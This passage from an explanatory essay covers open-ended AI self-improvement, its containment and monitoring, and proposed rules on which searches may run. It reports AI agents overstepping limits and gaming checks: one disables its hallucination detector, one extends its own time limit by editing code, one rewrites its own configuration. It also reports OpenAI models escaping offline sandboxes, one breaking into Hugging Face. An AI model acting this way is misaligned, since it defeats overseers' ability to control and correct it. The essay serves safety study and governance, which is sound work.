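where K is the computing power for research, L is research labour by people and AI, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether existing progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

The function F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can replace experiments, for instance through better choices of what to test. Growth is then explosive if φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, thinking and experiments are complements, so extra researchers eventually achieve little without more chips. Growth is then explosive only if φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for example, growth is explosive if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

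They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing wages and computing prices between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave opposite answers:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in general | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace compute |

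A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive.

The data are too weak to decide between the models. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

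Later models have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of data, human labour, and computing power, both for training and for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether such shortages would prevent an explosion.

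Even in the pessimistic model, progress has no upper limit. With φ = 0.5 and a fixed supply of chips, the quality of algorithms eventually grows as the square of time. A compute bottleneck would rule out explosive growth from software alone, but not slower growth or generality, and companies can also buy more chips.

### The compute needed to repeat evolution

Several researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of general intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail each neuron needs. In her 2020 report on AI timelines, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations in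 total over the course of evolution. A machine performing 10²¹ operations per second would need about three trillion years to do that many.

The computation required could be higher than Cotra's figure, which covers the animals' nervous systems but not the environment that a simulation would also have to provide in some form. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it did so on only one planet in a trillion. Repeating the same amount of computation might therefore usually fail. They think abilities that evolved several times independently, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses, give some evidence against extreme luck, but weaker evidence about the final steps to human intelligence.

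The computation required could also be far lower if, as Clune bets, researchers can leave out much of what evolution did. Natural selection could act only as fast as animals grew up and reproduced, and it often favored traits unrelated to intelligence, such as disease resistance. Cotra gave the evolution figure only 10% weight in her forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that such comparisons are not very informative, since an AI would use its computing power completely differently from biology.

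Later events suggest that broad competence does not require 10⁴¹ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, less than a trillionth of a percent of Cotra's figure. But GPT-4 learned from human writing, and so from the results of evolution. The estimates are still a reason to doubt that something like Tierra will produce general intelligence from scratch by closely imitating evolution. They don't apply to a search that starts from a foundation model, and they don't prove a limit on generality or endless growth.

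### Whether a capable AI would choose to improve itself

A system might also be able to improve itself but choose not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would have the same reason people have to fear a more capable successor. The successor might pursue different goals and compete with the original for resources.

Copying the original's training objective would not solve this problem. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal because that earned it rewards. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting metal is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The original would regard that successor as a failure, even though it made more paper clips. The original also could not easily copy its real goals, which would be spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

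Salib therefore thinks the order in which an AI gains three abilities is crucial. He expects it to recognise the danger of self-improvement first, then learn to improve itself, and finally learn to control its successors' goals. If so, it would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it could control those goals. He adds that AIs might cooperate to prevent improvement more easily than people can, for instance by showing each other their code.

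Salib's argument applies only to an AI that has its own goals, wants to protect them, and can refuse. The DGM's outer loop keeps a modified agent if it passes the tests, regardless of its parent's preferences. Companies can also train successors themselves, and Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research when people direct it to. These cases show that AI can contribute to its own replacement without choosing to for its own ends, though they don't refute Salib, since current models may lack the stable goals he describes. He also expects the pause at about human level, so AI could still become general even if he is right.

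## Containing and monitoring a run

None of these limits keeps a search narrow, so the people who run one have to restrict what it can affect and watch what it produces. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue that this is harder for open-ended search than for ordinary machine learning, because there is a trade-off between control and creativity.

### Control and creativity

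In ordinary machine learning, designers can usually reward roughly what they want, such as a classifier's accuracy. The designers of an open-ended search reward something else, such as novelty or survival, and hope that it leads to what they want. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents may also acquire drives of their own. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but many people pursue sex while using birth control.

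This indirectness makes the search hard to control but also helps make it creative. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they may also discover new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share, so they may discover very little.

Biology gives mixed evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended search. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

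How much a control reduces a search's creativity depends on what it restricts. A sandbox hindered the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) little, because its agents needed few outside resources to fix Python projects. A rule that accepted only improvements would have abandoned the line of agents that led to its best SWE-bench agent, and the Two-Gate rule would probably have rejected every change. Limiting what a search can affect therefore often hinders it less than limiting which agents it can produce, but only the second kind of limit directly affects generality.

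One of the 2020 paper's more practical proposals is to measure how predictable a search is while the stakes are low. Researchers would run the search for a while, copy its whole state, and continue the copies separately with different random choices. If the copies end up with similar abilities, the later part of the run is fairly predictable. Splitting a $22,000 run like the DGM's into ten copies at the halfway point would cost about $121,000 in total. If none of the ten developed a particular ability, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such copies would develop it (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

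Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for "selective discovery", in which a search must find good solutions of some kinds but never good solutions of others. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Both versions need a list of things to avoid, so neither covers abilities that nobody has foreseen.

Two further proposals depend less on such a list. People could choose which candidates reproduce, as they did on Picbreeder, and models trained on their choices could then do much of the selecting. Researchers could also develop tools that automatically explain how a new architecture works, since working this out by hand might take enormous effort.

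### Oversight that changes with the system

In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) stress that a safety test covers only what existed when someone ran it. They define the risk of a future artifact A as

R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

where h(A) is the harm it does and M is what the observer knows at the time. An artifact is acceptably safe if R(A) is at most some threshold ε. One artifact can pass while a later one, judged with the same knowledge, fails. Passing early tests therefore does not certify the rest of a run.

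In one reported case, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

Sheth and colleagues want oversight, constraints and tests to change along with the system. Monitors that use little compute could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable models or to people, who could also decide which results the search may build on. The monitors might also evolve to recognise new kinds of artifact. Designers could keep the search close to behaviour they know to be safe, or limit how much more complex each artifact may be than the last. Benchmarks would become harder and broader as the system changed, and testers would try to make the whole process fail, not just one finished model.

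These are research directions, and Sheth and colleagues report no experiments with them. An evolving monitor could avoid gradually falling behind as a fixed one does, but people would have to check the monitor's behaviour too. A cap on the size of each step is easier to apply and gives reviewers time, but it doesn't limit where the search can end up, because many small steps can add up to a large one.

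The 2026 paper also claims that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in open-ended AI must make the third worse. As an example, it reports that OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch and that its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that security lagged behind growth in one case, but it doesn't show that the lag was unavoidable.

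### Safeguards in the self-modification experiments

The teams behind the DGM and Hyperagents used simpler safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to the host computer | New abilities that develop inside it |
| Time and resource limits | Endless loops and runaway costs | Harmful changes that need little computation |
| Checks hidden from the agents (DGM) | Edits written to suit the checker | Edits that corrupt the records it relies on |
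| A log of every code change | Where a problem began | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Fixed scoring, and in most experiments fixed selection of parents | Agents that rewrite their own scores | Flaws in the score itself |

A sandbox limits what an agent can affect but doesn't limit what it can learn to do. Unlike the programs in Ray's virtual machine, a better coding agent is useful only if people eventually take it out of the sandbox. The DGM's sandbox also could not be completely closed, because its agents had to send requests to a foundation model on another company's servers.

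The log is useful only if people read it. The DGM's SWE-bench run made 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, few enough for one person to review. The DGM team read the code changes and caught the agent that had disabled its hallucination detector.

That case also shows why checks should sit outside the code that a system can edit. Otherwise, selection favours any edit that raises the score by weakening a check, even if the edit does so by accident. The researchers had hidden the detector, but the agents could still edit the code that produced its evidence. It would be safer for the computer that runs the tools to record each tool call in a file that the agent cannot write to.

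Limits on a run are also safer when the surrounding system enforces them. The AI Scientist's pipeline extended its time limit by editing its own code, which it could not have done if the surrounding system had enforced the limit.

### Testing for abilities nobody selected for

None of these safeguards would reveal that a coding agent had become better at negotiation. Repeated tests on unrelated tasks might, if testers followed a procedure like this:

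1. Before the run, they choose tests in many domains that have nothing to do with the selection score, and keep them where the agents cannot read them.
2. They record the starting agent's results.
3. At regular intervals, they give the same tests to agents from the archive, with the same foundation model and the same budget for each task.
4. They report large gains to people, who decide whether the run should continue.

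The test results should not go to the outer loop. If the search automatically discarded every agent that raised an alarm, it would start to select agents that do badly on those particular tests but may still have the ability being tested.

Chance will also produce some apparent gains. Suppose the testers use 20 domains with 100 tasks each and check one agent at eight points in the run, making 160 comparisons with the starting agent. If both agents solve about half the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance about four times per run. At 3.5 standard errors, false alarms would occur in fewer than one run in 25, but the tests would usually miss real gains of less than 25 percentage points.

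With 1,000 tasks per domain, the stricter threshold falls to about 8 points, but the tests require ten times as many task attempts. Even the smaller version requires 18,000 attempts, including the starting agent's, more than the DGM's agents made in the whole SWE-bench run.

Some studies have tested agents on tasks beyond those used to improve them, but they do not report repeated tests for unplanned gains during a run. The DGM team tested its agents on other programming tasks, and the Hyperagents team tested transfer to mathematics grading, but both were looking for transfer they hoped to find. Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on mathematics and science after training it to play games, and found that its scores had fallen. Sheth and colleagues propose evolving benchmarks but have not built one.

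AI companies test unfinished models for certain dangerous abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that its Astra model, then still in development, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI identified this possible ability before release, but it was already looking for it. Any fixed set of tests is limited to some degree to the abilities its designers thought to check. It can also miss skills that appear only with practice, such as the hyperagents' skill at improving other agents.

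### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI has had to revise its containment methods after several incidents. In July 2026, one of its research models got past the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models.

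OpenAI's models now go through research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, they train without live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage because it can't yet count on the models to behave as intended. To test the containment, it continually has its strongest models try to break out. Employees then use a model for practical work before its public release. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

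Containment failed again on September 20, when an agent that should have been working offline reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rules, as Help Net Security describes them, expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

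OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company decided not to continue training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised what it did.

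The episode also tested OpenAI's safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying that its safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false but the second held, so monitoring was useful as an extra layer of protection, though deciding to stop was the slowest part of the response.

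In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central mechanism for stopping jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, which the software running the models checks with Control Room before it produces output. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop a job, the software refuses that job's requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Research jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case. In serious cases, a monitor can order the stop itself, which should reduce delays like the one in September.

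OpenAI kept the halt mechanism out of the code for each experiment because researchers write and often change that code. This reason applies even more strongly to code that an agent rewrites. An agent like those in the DGM could change its entire scaffold and would still have to request every output through the same checkpoint. The protection would be weaker for a system that could run its own model elsewhere.

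A fast halt helps only after someone or something has recognised a problem. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. A model that became unexpectedly good at many things but behaved well would probably not set them off. The monitors add an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity they watch.

Tests can also become outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model trained for very long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions instead of single steps. This is a version of the changing oversight that Sheth and colleagues want, except that people make the changes. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations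 in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI designed the safeguards around the old ones.

Outsiders will also check some of this work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models and monitor training runs, which is close to the interpretability work Ecoffet and colleagues called for in 2020. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

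### Keeping people in the improvement loop

Most of these measures leave the search to AI and have people supervise it. In a 2025 paper, the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose a different goal, co-improvement. Developers would train AI to do research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments, instead of trying to build AI that improves itself without people. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer, because people would stay involved and become more capable themselves. They also expect it to be faster, because full self-improvement may take a long time to achieve.

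The claim about speed has some support, since current agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. The claim about safety depends on people understanding the changes they approve. That could be difficult even at a slow pace, because a harmful edit can look routine, like the one that disabled the DGM's detector.

AI systems may also change faster than people can review them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, and that training involves large numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one. If 10,000 agents each made one change an hour and each review took ten minutes, keeping up would require about 1,700 people working without a break.

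Reviewers could check a random sample, but if they looked at 1% of the changes, any single harmful change would have a 99% chance of escaping review. They could leave most of the checking to another model, which may share the agents' blind spots if it comes from the same family. The search could also pause at fixed points for human review. A-Evolve-Training ran for four rounds over several weeks, so people could have reviewed each new search policy before the next round began. For a system like the DGM, reviewers might check only the agents that are about to become parents.

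Waiting slows the search, so a company that waits may fall behind one that does not, unless the law holds both to the same rules. If Weston and Foerster are right that working with people is faster, companies have a reason to do so even without such a law. But that reason would disappear once AI became better than people at choosing what to research, and people would then need another reason to stay involved.

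## Proposed rules on which searches may be run

A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing a search down. But it would have to define which searches it covers, and the definitions proposed so far all have serious problems.

### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The most detailed attempt accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would limit the computation used to train AI and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. Better algorithms could still make AI more capable on the same chips, so *Article VIII* restricts research as well. It covers:

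- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable ones), if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
- training methods that are decentralised or suited to consumer hardware;
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A new International Superintelligence Agency would classify all such research as either Controlled or Banned. States would monitor Controlled research and let the agency review it. They would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The article gives no criteria for telling the two classes apart. The agency's Research Controls division would interpret the boundary and could propose changes to it. In an emergency, the agency's director could change it immediately, but the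 change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it.

Article VIII doesn't mention open-ended search or self-modification. On a plain reading, it would treat the systems in the earlier sections roughly as follows:

| System | What it searches for | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Faster kernels and better chip circuits, among other things | Restricted for these uses |
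| A-Evolve-Training and ASI-Evolve | Training recipes, architectures and data | Restricted if the results would improve frontier models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and hyperagents | Better scaffolds | Probably not restricted |
| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | Unclear |
| Tierra | Nothing in particular | Possibly restricted as AI outside machine learning |

The draft probably doesn't cover the DGM, because its definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The DGM made large gains without changing the parameters of its foundation model. The agency could change the definition, but it would then have to decide how to treat the many programmers who write prompts and tools for AI agents.

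POET counts as training because the draft's definition includes curriculum training and search methods that don't use gradients. But anyone could run training below 10²² operations without oversight. If each attempt lasts 2,000 time steps, 60,000 iterations of POET with 20 walkers require less than 10¹⁶ operations in the walkers' networks. Article VIII would then apply only if POET's ideas could improve frontier models, which would have been hard to judge in 2019.

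Larger runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would face stricter rules. Before the run, the developer would have to submit all the training code, and the agency would approve a set of small changes that the developer could make during it. A developer could hardly list in advance the changes that a search would make to its own training procedure, so this requirement would probably exclude most self-modification of that kind.

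Under the draft, each state would also set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries that turn out to be restricted research. A company whose search unexpectedly produced an agent that was good at improving other agents could report it this way, but it would have to notice the skill first.

### Tests for a permitted search

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a related agreement led by the United States and China. It would stop dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications. In an online discussion of the agreement, a reader suggested several ways to draw the line, presenting them as bad ideas meant to prompt better ones:

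- Researchers must declare a specific task, such as driving a car. Predicting text would be too broad.
- Nobody may search "algorithmically rich" spaces, or greatly enrich or speed up an existing search.
- Researchers must show, by removing parts of a system, that it needs knowledge specific to its domain.
- A system is off limits if other researchers can copy it into another domain and it works well there.
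- A system is off limits if testers can use it to do certain listed things.
- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to the domain.

One of the agreement's drafters replied that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII.

The ban on algorithmically rich spaces has no exact definition, but it presumably covers spaces that contain programs for a very wide range of computations. The DGM searches over Python programs, so it would be banned. The original POET would probably be allowed, because its walkers can only control four motors. Enhanced POET might not be, because its way of describing landscapes greatly enriches an existing search.

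This test matches the risk fairly well, since a coding agent could learn far more than a walker. But it would also ban Tierra, whose programs did little except copy themselves, and AlphaEvolve's search for better caching rules.

POET, by contrast, did as well on the original obstacle courses with a domain-general measure of novelty as with the hand-made one, so the search didn't need that piece of domain knowledge. On this evidence, POET would fail the removal test, even though every walker it produced was a specialist.

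Whether the DGM passes depends on what the testers remove. If they removed its foundation model's knowledge of programming, the DGM would stop working and would therefore pass. If they removed only the coding-specific diagnosis step, it might well fail, because hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot without one. Allowing the first kind of removal would make the test far too easy, since an agent built on a foundation model can need programming knowledge to program and still know about everything else.

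### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for which searches people may run. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covered both faster progress and fully automating a research team's work.

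Apart from the superhuman scientist, these thresholds measure how much human work AI replaces or how fast progress becomes. METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before would be well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, though METR was studying Anthropic. A search that slowly produced a much broader agent might not cross any of these thresholds.

In November 2026, Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period between training each new frontier model and using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from capability research, since the DGM's researchers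 used much the same loop to reduce hallucinations and to raise coding scores.

### Limits based on perplexity

A different approach is to limit how capable the models themselves become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist uses the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ),

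where N is the number of tokens (pieces of text) and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's observations that GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. These would not be fully unintended, because OpenAI aims for broad ability, but new abilities can be hard to foresee even when the loss falls fairly smoothly.

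Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a violation.

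Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a capability index from Epoch AI:

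| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can train models to maximize their scores.

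Pachocki had already acknowledged part of this problem in a caveat, included in Mint's *Explained*, that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. The gap between loss and capability is just as large for self-modifying agents, since the DGM's foundation model had exactly the same loss at the end of the run as at the beginning. A limit on loss would still restrict such searches indirectly, because much of an agent's breadth comes from its foundation model.

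An evaluator at METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. The draft treaty's compute limits share this problem, since they would become less effective whenever training became more efficient.

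Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be more likely than a limit on loss to reveal a self-improving loop, if someone can measure the speed-up.

### Showing that a loop stays below a threshold

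Very little technical work addresses how a developer could show that a loop is not improving itself past an agreed threshold. Chen and colleagues describe measurement good enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in their survey are mainly about theory, limits or safety. They know of no measurement in those papers that follows one system as it improves first its output, then its evaluator, then its research method.

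The hyperagents' imp@50 is close to the measure a regulator would need, but a low score proves little, because the agent might succeed with 500 attempts, on other tasks, or with a newer foundation model. No program can decide such questions for every system, so a developer would need an argument about its particular loop, with stated limits on the model, the tools and the length of the run.

Checking a loop that someone else runs is harder still. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) calls verification of a research ban one of the weak points of the treaty plan. He suggests interviews, whistleblowers and auditors based inside companies. He thinks this might be manageable while people do the research, because the leading AI companies employ only one or two thousand technical staff, and perhaps 100,000 people work in the wider field. Once AI does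 most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is using models for AI development.

That would be difficult with a system like the DGM. Because it does no training, its requests to a foundation model would look much like ordinary use of a coding assistant to someone monitoring the chips. The draft treaty allows such use, and its proposal to slow the connections between chips is meant mainly to prevent large training runs. The treaty also leaves groups of chips below the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s largely unmonitored. The small open model that Liu and colleagues improved with their successor to the DGM can run on one or two H100s.

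Anthropic described a similar problem in June 2026, when it called for a way to slow self-improving AI and let all sides verify the slowdown. According to Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued development during a slowdown could take the lead.

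### The case against restrictions

Broad restrictions would prevent useful work, and Article VIII would cover some of AlphaEvolve's most valuable uses. OpenAI argues that people should keep building smarter AI because AI already speeds up scientific discovery and helps people find treatments and defend against cyberattacks. The draft treaty's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt training runs for purposes such as medicine, but Article VIII has no similar exemption for research. The agency could classify useful projects as Controlled, but researchers would not know beforehand whether it would.

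Restrictions could also prevent safety research. The DGM's hallucination experiment showed how a self-modifying agent can disable a detector, and researchers can measure imp@50 only by letting agents improve each other. A ban on all self-improvement loops would make it harder to develop the measurements needed for a more precise rule.

Vague boundaries create legal problems too. Scher acknowledges that a default ban on research might violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Scher points out that governments already ban research on biological weapons, but a biological weapon is much easier to recognise than a search that might become general.

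Another common objection is that a country will lose its lead if it restricts its own developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It concludes that limiting compute or automated AI research would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

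Supporters of restrictions reply that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is, and that this is a reason to stop well before it. That argument is stronger for large training runs than for a small search like POET, where a ban would add little safety. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that even Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who sees a need to cap the rate of progress, doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

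Mowshowitz also describes a more modest proposal from Apollo Research, which wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research loop they have automated. Regulators would not have to separate general searches from narrow ones, and the rule would interfere much less with useful research. It would depend on companies measuring their automation honestly and in comparable ways, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet do.
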